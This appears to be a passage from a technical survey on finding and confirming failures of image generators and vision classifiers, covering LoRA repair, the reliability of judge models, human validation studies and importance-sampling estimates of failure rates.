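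PPO may not have learned much either. The paper's word lists appear to be swapped, since the list after screening is longer than the one before. If the shorter list was used, there were 64 combinations, and choosing among them uniformly at random would give an entropy of 6 bits, almost the same as PPO's 5.95. The three algorithms also did not all find the same worst combination, so this experiment gives little evidence that reinforcement learning finds failures better than random sampling.

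### Repairing a failure

After the search, a person looks at a summary of the failures and decides which ones matter. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails equally often in snow and in rain. In a tropical city, a person would repair only the failures in rain. They say this step takes one to four pieces of feedback, but that excludes the 1,000 ratings that people gave as rewards in the first study.

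To repair Stable Diffusion, they used another generator, DALL·E 3, to draw equal numbers of men and women for the combination that failed most. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures with LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation). If $W_0$ is one of the generator's weight matrices and $x$ is its input, LoRA computes

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

Training changes only the much smaller matrices $A$ and $B$, while $W_0$ stays frozen. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a LoRA of rank 4 (the rank used in the follow-up) has 6,144 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

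The ratio of men to women in the pictures fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to 54%. The number of pictures in which people couldn't tell the person's gender fell by 43%. The follow-up gives the same figures, so it probably reports the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

The combination that failed most also changed, from a "distinctive" artist in a research centre to a "distinctive" scientist in a corporate office. This change alone doesn't show that the repair caused a new failure, because once the worst combination is fixed, another becomes the worst. To find out whether the repair made any combination worse, a tester would have to compare each one's success rate before and after.

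Although the method didn't need labelled failures, it needed a second generator that could produce the missing images. A developer whose generator is already the best available may have to use real photographs instead.

### Generators released in 2026

No published search of this kind seems to cover a generator released in 2026. FailureAtlas appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, but its main result is for SD1.5.

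*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) tests more recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image. Each generator draws one picture for each of 48 fixed prompts. One picture can reveal a mistake, such as garbled text, but not how often the generator makes it. A language model writes the marking criteria for each picture after seeing it, so the criteria for the same prompt can differ between generators.

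Generating the pictures for a small concept search on a new generator need not take long. Testing the 758 entities alone takes 18,950 pictures, or about ten hours at 1.9 seconds each. The judge is also most reliable on entities. However, a good generator may draw nearly all of them correctly, and the tester would then have to move on to attributes, where the judge makes more mistakes.

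## Checking that a found failure is real

A judge model's failure reports are less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 pictures, of which 20 are real failures. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good pictures. It then flags 18 real failures and 49 good pictures, so only 27% of its 67 reports are correct.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of pictures that are real failures, $h$ the share of those that the judge flags, and $k$ the share of good pictures that it flags by mistake. The share of its reports that are real is

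$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)k}.$$

If 20% of the pictures were failures, 82% of the same judge's reports would be real. If only 0.2% were failures, about 3% of its reports would be real. A judge that works well on an old generator can therefore give mostly false alarms on a better one, even if its error rates stay the same.

### Why searching makes a judge less reliable

The 5% in this example applies to pictures that weren't selected for their scores. A search program tries many variants of each picture and keeps one that the judge flags. Suppose it tries 25 variants of each of the 1,000 pictures, and none of its changes turns a good picture into a real failure. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one variant of $1-0.95^{25}\approx72\%$ of the good pictures. The tester would get about 728 reports, of which only 20, or under 3%, would be real.

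Real searches usually do better than this, because a judge tends to give variants of one picture the same verdict and some changes do create real failures. But choosing by score has a similar effect. If a judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a program picks the highest-scoring of 25 equally good pictures, the winner's score will be about 0.2 too high on average. With 1,000 pictures, it will be about 0.32 too high. A gradient search can produce larger errors, because it can change a picture in ways that specifically increase the judge's error, as SAGE did with its first classifiers.

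The judge that guided a search therefore can't confirm the failures the search found. The tester needs people to check them, or a second judge with a different design and different training data.

### Four checks

When the tested model is a classifier or detector, a candidate has to pass four checks:

1. **The picture is plausible.** *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* calls an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. This is a weaker demand than realism, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog can look fake and still clearly show a dog.
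2. **It still shows the intended thing.** A clear picture of a hen is valid, but it is no use as a test of whether the model recognises cocks.
3. **The tested model's answer is wrong.** A picture can have more than one right answer. If a pizza lies on a plate, "plate" may be acceptable too.
4. **The failure recurs.** An answer that changes back when someone saves the picture in another format says little about the model.

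Each check may reject only a few pictures, but together the checks can reject many. If 95%, 85%, 97% and 95% of the remaining pictures pass the four checks in turn, only 74% of the original pictures pass all four.

When the generator is the tested model, a picture that fails the first or second check may be the kind of failure the tester is looking for. The tester then has to find out whether the judge was right to reject it.

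### What people made of earlier candidates

In 2022 Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check the output of five test generators. Every test started from a 5 in the handwritten-digit and house-number datasets, and from a pizza in ImageNet. Each tool supplied 100 misclassified pictures for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. Two people classified each picture and could answer that it showed nothing from the dataset.

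The table combines their published percentages into the number of candidates that both people found valid and that still showed the original class.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten 5 | House number 5 | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 69 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 98 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| Sinvad | A generator's latent code | 56 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 5 of 20 |
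| Feature Perturbations | Values inside a GAN | 50 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| DeepJanus | A vector drawing | 89 of 100 | 4 of 100 | not tested |

Sinvad's results on house numbers show why the first check isn't enough. Both people found 67 of the 100 pictures valid, but only six still showed a 5. Most of the others were good pictures of a different digit. People also had trouble with the small, blurry house numbers, and disagreed about whether roughly a quarter to a third of each tool's pictures were valid. The table counts those pictures as unconfirmed, though some may have been real failures.

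Two years later, Maryam and colleagues used nearly the same design, with 364 people, to check the candidates from the search that began with the pizzas. These are the results for their diffusion generator:

| Task | Small step: candidates | Valid | Right class | Large step: candidates | Valid | Right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
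| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78 | 47 | 29 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Over all five tasks and both step sizes, 316 of 774 diffusion-generated candidates (41%) passed both checks, compared with 202 of 694 (29%) for the GANs. Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts at the large step are 37 and 5. That is 32 more labels, but only about seven times as many.

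Smaller steps did not reliably give better candidates. For house numbers, the share of real failures was 23% with the small step and 4% with the large one, but for teddy bears the large step did slightly better.

The share of found failures that survives inspection ranges from 4% to 92% in this one study, even with the same search program throughout. A tester therefore can't assume that a survival rate from a paper will hold for a new task. A judge's usefulness also depends on this rate. If a judge accepted 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false ones, nearly all the small-step pizzas it accepted would be real failures, but only about 44% of the large-step house numbers it accepted would be.

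### HyNeA's human study

People still saw the original class in about 79% of the failures that HyNeA reported on ImageNet, so those failures count as real. The study also measured how realistic the images were and how often people were unsure.

| Method | Still shows the class | Realism (0 to 1) | People unsure | Distinct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.75 | 2.5% | 20 |
| GIFTbench | 46.3% | 0.44 | 7.5% | 4 |
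| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.39 | 7.5% | 20 |

Weissl and colleagues divided the pictures into two batches and randomly assigned each person to one. A batch contained one picture per class from each method, plus a question to catch people who weren't paying attention. GIFTbench has only two classes, so it contributed two pictures to each batch. People rated how realistic each picture was and said whether it showed the class, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The two batches received 11 and 9 usable responses.

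Each HyNeA picture therefore got about ten votes, or 200 in all, but votes on the same picture are not independent. The study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336. Kappa measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is complete agreement. If we use it as a rough estimate of how alike the votes on one picture are, ten votes per picture make the sample

$$1+(10-1)\times 0.336\approx 4$$

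times less informative than independent votes would. The 200 votes are then worth about 50, and the 95% margin of error on 78.7% is about 11 percentage points either way. For GIFTbench's four pictures, the margin is about 31 points.

Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA's advantage over GIFTbench is statistically significant (p = 0.0088). Their signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.06 from four pairs, so the pairs can't have been the four GIFTbench pictures and were probably people or votes. If so, the result shows that people agreed about these pictures, but not that other GIFTbench pictures would do as badly. When Maryam's team checked far more GIFTbench pictures of the same two classes, about 69% survived the check on average. HyNeA may still be better than GIFTbench, but the Weissl study can't establish by how much. HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry has much better support, with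 20 pictures on each side and a gap of 50 points.

The 79% could also be too high. Three of the ten classes are sharks, two are rays, and two are the cock and the hen. HyNeA steers each picture towards the classifier's second choice, which for a tiger shark may well be another shark. Someone who can't tell the two apart would answer "yes" for either, and the study doesn't mention teaching participants the difference. Participants also weren't asked whether the classifier's new answer was acceptable, so the survey covers only the first two checks.

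However, some of the rejected pictures may have been wrong before HyNeA steered them. The survey included no unsteered pictures, so it can't show how many of the 21% were the generator's mistakes.

### Comparing a picture with the training data

Inspection takes people's time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Riccio and Tonella tested two tools, DAIV and SelfOracle, that check only whether a picture is valid. Both compress and rebuild the picture with a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the tested model. The autoencoder rebuilds pictures well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the picture is invalid.

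The tools differ in how they set the limit. DAIV needs a second dataset of pictures that don't belong to the task, and picks the limit that best separates them from pictures that do. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training data and sets the limit to reject a chosen share of ordinary pictures, here 0.01%.

The tools agreed with people about validity 78% of the time on average, which the paper calls a good match, but the detailed counts are much less encouraging. Both tools accepted every pizza picture, so their 87% accuracy there only reflects the share of pizza pictures that people found valid. Both also accepted all 19 handwritten digit pictures that people found invalid. Among the digit pictures on which two people agreed, the tools rejected only ones that people could read.

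The two autoencoder-based validity checkers did worst on pictures made by steering a generator. People judged 26 of the pictures from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, the two methods that work this way, to be invalid, and neither checker flagged any of them. This is unsurprising, because an image generator and an autoencoder trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Some of Sinvad's pizza pictures were incoherent patches of familiar textures, which the autoencoders could rebuild easily.

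Maryam's team left such tools out of their study because they don't check whether the class has changed. Two newer approaches learn from human judgements instead. One is *DeepNaqqal* (2026), by Maryam, Biagiola, Tonella and Riccio, which trains a validator to match people's judgements. Duan, Lin and Yang write in *VLTEST* (2026) that *DeepNaqqal* predicts whether a picture is valid but doesn't address whether the expected answer has changed.

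Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combine several measures of how two images differ to judge whether test pictures are valid. They use active learning, in which a program picks the pictures that would be most useful for a person to label next. They report an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier methods given the same amount of manual work, with about 7.5% of the improvement coming from active learning. However, if 5% of pictures were invalid and the tool was right 97% of the time on both valid and invalid ones, more than a third of the pictures it rejected would be valid.

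### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can check a picture's class as well as its validity. *FineGRAIN*, released in December 2025, tested vision-language models as judges of text-to-image generators. For a prompt such as "Three dogs", a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", a vision-language model answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. People marked each of more than 3,750 pictures as a success or a failure.

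*FineGRAIN*'s judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an earlier method that estimates how likely a picture is to show what a text describes. But people labelled about 67% of the five generators' pictures as failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed with them about as often on the full set.

*FineGRAIN* describes a filter that keeps only prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and one failed. A judge that always gave the same answer would probably do worse on those prompts. However, the filter can't have applied to every category, because all five generators failed every time on counting several objects and on long pieces of text. The paper reports near-human performance for the judge in those two categories, but the judge had no good pictures to reject by mistake, so the high agreement there shows only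 that it can recognise failures.

VQAScore had the opposite problem, passing more than 70% of the failures on long text, where it agreed with people less than 30% of the time. It also scored a failed picture of someone hitting a sand-covered drum higher (0.967 out of 1) than the only correct one, in which the sand flew up (0.909).

The researchers noticed that, for some kinds of failure, the vision-language model did worse when it was also given the original prompt, because it was then more likely to confirm that the picture was right. It also often missed distorted human bodies, and sometimes explained them as optical illusions. A tester should therefore ask "What animal is this?" rather than "Is this a cat?", and have people check for distorted bodies.

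A judge's error rates also have to be measured on images from the generator under test. By human judgement, Flux succeeded on 51% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion XL on 21%, so the same judge would have many more good Flux pictures to wrongly flag as failures. A newer generator may also make subtler mistakes that the judge misses.

### A judge that people have checked

VLTest builds the checks into an automated test of vision-language models, which edits a photograph, rewords the question about it, or does both. It edits the photograph by encoding it as a grid of "visual words", replacing the most common ones throughout the grid, and decoding the result. A model that answered the original question correctly should give the same answer afterwards, provided the edits haven't changed the right answer.

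Filters that need little compute first remove edits that are likely to have changed the correct answer. Before filtering, 86.5% of edited images still had the same correct answer as the original. The image filter, which keeps only images whose features stay close to the original's, raised this to 95.4% but also discarded about 9% of the images whose answer hadn't changed.

When a model's answer no longer matches the reference, the program has a candidate. A judge model then checks it in two separate steps:

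1. It compares the edited input with the original and its known answer, and decides whether that answer still holds. It doesn't see the tested model's answer, so that can't influence the decision.
2. It looks at the tested model's answer and decides whether it is wrong.

The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, comes from a different family than any of the tested models, so it is less likely to share their mistakes. The search never uses the judge's verdicts to choose its edits, so it cannot learn to exploit the judge's errors.

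In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 candidates (81.7%). In 14.8% of cases the right answer had changed, while only 2.1% of inputs were invalid or left the judge undecided. In another 1.4%, the tested model had given a correct answer that wasn't on the list, such as a synonym. As with the house numbers, changed answers caused far more false failures than ruined pictures. The judge most often confirmed candidates in which only the image had changed, at rates of 86% to 92%.

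Nine graduate students then checked samples of the confirmed failures. Two students labelled each one without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed that 88.8% to 94.6% of these were real failures, depending on the task and the type of failure. The samples were small, so one figure of 92.3%, for example, has a 95% interval from 79.1% to 98.4%. The students also checked 200 rejected candidates and agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections.

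By these numbers, human judges would count roughly three-quarters of VLTest's candidates as real failures. This is close to HyNeA's 79%, though the tasks differ too much to compare the two directly. VLTest's figure is better supported because the students agreed well with each other (0.82 and 0.88 on a scale similar to kappa) and also checked whether the model's answer was wrong.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether failures came from the combination of an image edit and a text edit. For each candidate, they ran the model on four matched inputs: neither edit, the image edit alone, the text edit alone, and both. The combination caused the failure only if the model answered the first three correctly and the last one wrongly.

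This procedure rejected 22.5% of the joint candidates. Checking the joint input itself rejected 19.7%, and checking the two single-edit cells rejected only another 2.8%, so the single-edit cells are mainly useful for finding the cause of a failure. They can't replace a check of the joint input, because in 8.3% of the joint candidates the answer stayed right under each edit alone but changed under both together.

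The unedited cell, which contains the photograph after encoding and decoding but with no edit, is also a useful control for steered images. Encoding and decoding alone changed the model's answer on 4% to 9% of the originals that VLTest later used. Without this control, a tester could blame the edit for an error that the image encoder caused.

### Whether the failure recurs

Commercial models can give different answers to the same input, and in VLTest this happened for between 2.3% and 4.7% of the original inputs. VLTest therefore called the models five more times for each cell of a candidate, and counted an answer as wrong only if at least three of the five new answers were wrong. If a model is wrong 20% of the time on some input, this rule counts its answer as wrong only about 6% of the time.

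An ordinary classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so rerunning it on an unchanged picture doesn't help confirm a failure. HyNeA and GIFTbench stop as soon as the label changes, which can leave the wrong class ahead by a tiny margin. A tester can check for this by cropping a few pixels, resizing the picture or saving it as a JPEG, and then running the classifier again. If the error disappears, it may still be real, but it is unlikely to matter much in use.

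A stronger test is whether the error also appears on other pictures of the same kind. The tester can generate these from new noise or look for similar real photographs, as Augustin's team did for CLIP's mistake with viaducts. An improvement after retraining can't replace this test.

### A minimal protocol

A tester can cover all four checks with a modest amount of work:

1. Draw a random sample from all the candidates before anyone has looked at them. The most striking ones make good illustrations but give a biased estimate.
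2. Mix in some unsteered pictures from the same generator, to see how often people reject those.
3. Have two people who know the classes name what each picture shows. Give them a list that includes "none of these" and "can't tell", and don't show them the model's answer.
4. Show them the model's answer and ask whether it is acceptable too.
5. Have a third person settle disagreements, and count a picture as unconfirmed if no two people agree.
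6. Test whether the confirmed failures recur.
7. Report how many candidates passed each step, with a margin of error.

If the tester expects a share $p$ of the candidates to be real and wants a 95% margin of error of $m$, the sample needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

pictures. The safe choice is $p=0.5$, which gives the largest sample. A search that produced only a few candidates needs a smaller one, $n/(1+(n-1)/N)$, where $N$ is the number of candidates.

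| Margin of error | If nothing is known ($p=0.5$) | If about 80% are real | If nothing is known and there are only 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 | 132 |
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 | 66 |
| ±15 points | 43 | 28 | 36 |
| ±20 points | 25 | 16 | 23 |

The formula is only approximate for small samples, especially if nearly all the candidates are real failures. A tester who wants separate figures for several classes needs a sample of this size for each class.

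Labelling more pictures is better than collecting more votes on each one. HyNeA's 200 votes on 20 pictures gave a margin of error of about 11 points. The same 200 votes spread over 100 pictures, with two votes each, would have given a margin of about 7 points.

When there are thousands of candidates, a tester can use an automated judge to check the ones that people don't see. People then need to label a sample of the candidates the judge accepts, to estimate how many aren't real failures, and a sample of those it rejects, to estimate how many real failures it misses. The tester has to repeat this labelling after changing the generator, the search or the judge.

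Labelling can be cheap. HyNeA's raters received about $2 for 23 questions, or 9 cents each. At that rate, two votes on each of 97 pictures would cost about $17, though experts on sharks or X-rays would charge far more. Suppose a search reported 400 candidates, and 78 of the 97 pictures passed every check. The tester could then report that about 80% of the candidates were real failures, with a margin of 8 points, which means between 290 and 353 real failures.

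## What found failures say about how often a model fails

A tester who has about 320 confirmed failures still doesn't know how often the model fails in use. Suppose a generator has one latent number $z$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the tested model fails whenever $z$ is above a threshold. A search that pushes $z$ upwards will find a failure every time whether the threshold is 3 or 5, even though the model fails on random draws about 4,700 times less often when it is 5. A success rate of 100% shows only that the search can get from its starting points to a failure.

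In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a self-driving car with a noisy sensor at a crossroads, where a second car arrives from one of four directions. For each direction, they trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that cause a collision. They also ran ordinary simulations, 707 million of them for the southern approach, to measure how often collisions happen when the sensor errors are not generated to cause them.

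| Second car comes from | Collisions in ordinary simulations | Collisions with generated sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21% |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9% |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.5% |

In ordinary simulations, collisions are about 520 times more common from the north than from the south, even though the southern approach looks the most dangerous and the northern one the safest in the last column.

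### Weighting steered failures

Importance weighting, usually called importance sampling, can recover the true rate if the tester knows how much steering changed the probability of each draw. Let $p(z)$ be the probability density of a code in ordinary use and $q(z)$ its density under steering. The failure rate $\pi$ is the total ordinary probability of the codes that fail, and multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

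$$\pi=\int_{\text{fail}}p(z)\,dz=\int_{\text{fail}}\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,q(z)\,dz .$$

The last integral is an average over steered draws. The tester can therefore draw $n$ codes from $q$, give each failure the weight $p/q$ and everything else the weight 0, and take the average:

$$\hat\pi=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{fails}}\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)} .$$

If steering makes a code 100 times more likely, a failure at that code counts as one hundredth of a failure.

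In the one-number example with a threshold of 3, $\pi$ is 0.00135. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, shows that plain sampling needs about $100/\pi$ draws for a relative error of 10%, which here means about 74,000. Now suppose the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 3, so that half of the draws fail. The weight is

$$\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}=\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{e^{-(z-3)^2/2}}=e^{4.5-3z},$$

so a failure at $z=3$ counts as 0.011 and one at $z=4$ as 0.00055. The average squared weight, with successes counting as 0, is $e^9$ times the chance that a standard normal number exceeds 6. That comes to about $4.39\pi^2$. Subtracting $\pi^2$ leaves a variance of $3.39\pi^2$ per draw, and $3.39/n$ falls to $0.1^2$ at about 340 draws.

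Steering harder makes the estimate worse. If the tester centres the draws on 6, 99.9% of them fail, but getting the error down to 10% takes about 26,600 draws. Most of the draws land far above 3, where ordinary codes almost never fall, so the estimate depends mostly on the few that land just above 3.

The steered draws also have to reach every kind of failure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) requires $q$ to cover the whole failure region. Suppose the model also fails below −3, which doubles the true rate to 0.0027. A sampler centred on 3 goes below −3 about once in a billion draws, so the tester would still estimate a rate of about 0.00135, with no sign that half of the failures are missing. Owen shows the same error with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the sampler towards the failures it has found. On a problem with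 two equally likely failure regions, the method concentrated on one and gave about half of the true probability.

A common safeguard is the defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws from the ordinary distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how badly the estimate can go wrong, but it is unlikely to find the missing region. With 340 draws, only 34 would come from the ordinary distribution, and they would miss the failures below −3 about 95% of the time.

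### Why this breaks down for latent codes

Suppose steering shifts each of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's latent code by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation. The code's typical length rises only from 128 to 128.6, which a check on length would not notice. But the code as a whole has moved a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{16{,}384}=12.8$. For a shift $\theta$, the weight is $e^{\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2-\theta\cdot z}$, and its mean square is

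$$e^{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}=e^{163.84}\approx10^{71}.$$

*Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that, in a large sample, the share of draws that effectively count is the inverse of this number. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, instead measure how far apart the two distributions are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and find that the number of draws the tester needs is roughly the exponential of that divergence. For this shift that is $e^{82}$, or about $4\times10^{35}$ draws, which is far fewer but still impossible.

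In practice the estimate would come out absurdly low. The weights average 1 in theory, but a typical one is about $3\times10^{-36}$, and even the largest of a million would probably be below a millionth. A tester can detect the problem by computing the effective sample size,

$$n_e=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single draw dominates.

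Owen estimates the chance that a software project takes more than 70 days, using only ten random numbers, the durations of its ten tasks. Making all ten tasks four times longer on average gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, and one run had 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the estimate was 0.0032%, with a standard error of about 1% of that figure.

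So a large number of dimensions isn't a problem in itself. If a classifier failed whenever one known combination of the 16,384 numbers exceeded 3, shifting the code in that direction would again take only 340 draws. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) similarly uses the shape of the failure region around its most likely point to get provably accurate estimates in high dimensions. Someone testing an image classifier would first have to find that point, and there may be many failure regions.

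Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition for weighting to work as failures get rarer or dimensions increase. The number of draws must be much larger than $p/(\pi q)$ for a typical ordinary failure. In the one-number example, this ratio is 741 for plain sampling and at most 8.2 for draws centred on 3. They also suggest that plain sampling may converge faster when both methods work.

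Most of the methods in the earlier sections don't provide a usable $q$. A genetic or gradient search turns a random starting code into a final one, but nobody has a practical way to compute the probability of reaching that final code. A search that stops as soon as the label changes also leaves most of the failure region unexplored. HyNeA leaves the code unchanged and trains added weights instead, so the original generator may be unable to produce the same picture from any code.

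### Tracking the weights during denoising

Guided diffusion can avoid this problem if the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. Each guided step then draws from a normal distribution with the same spread as the unguided one but a different centre. The program can compute the ratio of the two densities with the same kind of formula as in the one-number example.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this in a method named DireSMC:

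1. The program starts with a group of random codes, each with weight 1.
2. At each denoising step, it guides every unfinished sample a little towards the rare event.
3. It multiplies each sample's weight by the unguided-to-guided density ratio, along with a correction for the guidance score that it removes at the end.
4. When a few samples hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones, drops most of the light ones and evens out the weights.
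5. It adds up the final weights of the samples that show the event and divides by the number of samples.

In theory, poor guidance makes the estimate less precise but still right on average. Subedi and colleagues tested DireSMC on a diffusion model that generates monthly climate maps, estimating the chance of an extremely hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest. For three events with probabilities of 0.31%, 0.021% and 0.0014%, the average estimates were within 4% of the figures from about ten million ordinary samples. DireSMC was 9, 47 and 1,413 times faster than ordinary sampling at reaching the same precision.

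An earlier attempt without step 4 did much less well. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, guided a climate model to produce tropical cyclones near Miami. When nearly every sample showed a cyclone, the weights varied so widely that they reduced the guidance to a tenth of its strength. For the most confident detections, they then had 38 guided cyclones instead of 6 ordinary ones, and the relative uncertainty fell from 41% to 34%. Each guided sample took 33 times as long, whereas about 1.5 times as many ordinary samples would have given the same improvement. (They give a figure of 2.25, but this corresponds to a larger improvement than the one from 41% to 34%.)

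Both teams worked with climate models, where a formula or a detector defines the event. A tester could try DireSMC on an image classifier by defining the event as a label that disagrees with the prompt. This would estimate the rate of candidate failures, and people would still have to check a sample of them. They should draw that sample in proportion to the weights, so that a strange image that ordinary use would almost never produce hardly affects the rate. The estimate would apply only to the generator's images, which may differ from the photographs the classifier will be used on.

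### Learning to sample failures

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to produce failures in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The method, DiFS, generates disturbances such as sensor errors instead of images. It needs a simulator and a robustness score, which measures how close a run came to failing, but no labelled failures:

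1. It draws 10,000 random disturbances, simulates them and records their scores.
2. It trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances for a requested score, and sets a threshold that separates the runs closest to failure, usually the closest half.
3. It requests new disturbances with scores between that threshold and outright failure, and simulates them.
4. It lowers the threshold, retrains on all the runs below it and repeats from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

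One test used a simulated lunar lander with 400 random sensor errors per landing. For comparison, Delecki and colleagues first collected 1,000 true failures by plain sampling. This took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then limited each method to 100,000 simulations.

| Method | Samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
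| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | none |

Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated failure at least as close as their fifth-nearest true failure. Density is high when generated failures fall where true failures are crowded together. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. It produced failures most often, but they were much the same, and it missed 97% of the others.

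DiFS's 67% also doesn't measure how often the lander fails, which is about once in 1.8 million landings. DiFS shows what the failures look like, but to estimate their rate, a tester would still need the density of each generated disturbance to compute the weights. Delecki and colleagues mention that diffusion models could provide densities, but they don't estimate a rate this way.

Wang and colleagues extended DiFS to varying starting positions in their crossroads experiment, and found that a method can cover more kinds of failure while producing failures less often. For the northern approach, the cross-entropy method caused collisions in 1.3% of its samples and had a coverage of 0.48, while the diffusion model caused collisions in 0.5% and had a coverage of 0.90. However, the diffusion model trained for 90 hours, compared with about 32 for the cross-entropy method, so some of its better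 coverage could come from the extra time.

### What diversity measures miss

Measuring coverage requires a set of true failures, which a tester of a new model doesn't have, so it is mainly useful for checking a search method on problems where plain sampling is practical. Even then, a set of 1,000 true failures has a 37% chance of containing no example of a kind that makes up one failure in a thousand. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a search finds different kinds of failure in the right proportions. If nine in ten true failures happen in fog, a search that finds mostly failures in sunshine can still have high coverage if it finds enough of both.

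Simpler measures, such as the average distance between the failures or the number of different wrong labels, don't need true failures, but they describe only the failures the search found. A hundred failures can look very different and still all come from one part of the failure region, and ruined pictures can make a set look more varied than it is. A tester can repeat the search from new starting points to see whether it finds new kinds of failure. If it doesn't, the search has probably found most of what it can reach, but there may be other kinds it can't reach.

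### Measuring a rate by plain sampling

For most testers, the practical way to estimate a failure rate is to use the found failures to choose where to look, then sample without steering. The tester can first mix a failing latent code $z^*$ with fresh noise, rescale the result to the usual length, and count how many of 100 such codes fail at a correlation with $z^*$ of, say, 0.97 or 0.8. If 60 fail at 0.97, the failure doesn't depend on one exact code.

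This local rate doesn't tell us how often the model fails in use, because users will never draw a code that close to $z^*$. Two random codes of 16,384 numbers almost always have a correlation between −0.03 and 0.03. A more useful test keeps the prompt and replaces all of the noise. If 3 of 1,000 new pictures fail, the failure rate for that prompt is about 0.3%.

Rates for groups can then give an overall rate, as long as the tester knows how common each group is. In Wiles and colleagues' fly test, the error rate was 0.72% with a flower in the prompt and 0.0014% without one. If 2% of the fly pictures in some application showed a flower and the lower rate held for the rest, the overall rate would be

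$$0.02\times0.72\%+0.98\times0.0014\%\approx0.016\%,$$

and about nine in ten of the errors would involve flowers. This is importance weighting again, but with a few groups whose shares the tester can measure instead of codes whose densities nobody can compute.

If no failure turns up, the tester can still give an upper limit. With a failure rate $\pi$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent pictures is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

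$$\pi=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 pictures without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With one failure in $n$ pictures, the limit is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$. If a judge checks the pictures and catches only a share $h$ of real failures, finding no failures gives a limit of $3/(hn)$. The limit holds only for the mixture of prompts the tester sampled, so 3,000 pictures of ordinary pizzas give no limit for pizzas in the dark.

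Plain sampling is also the fairest way to compare two classifiers, because both can label the same pictures. Suppose that among 10,000 pictures, both fail on 20, only the first fails on 12 and only the second fails on 4. The shared failures don't help to show which classifier is better, and two equally good classifiers would split the other 16 at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. The tester would need more pictures to be sure that the second is better.

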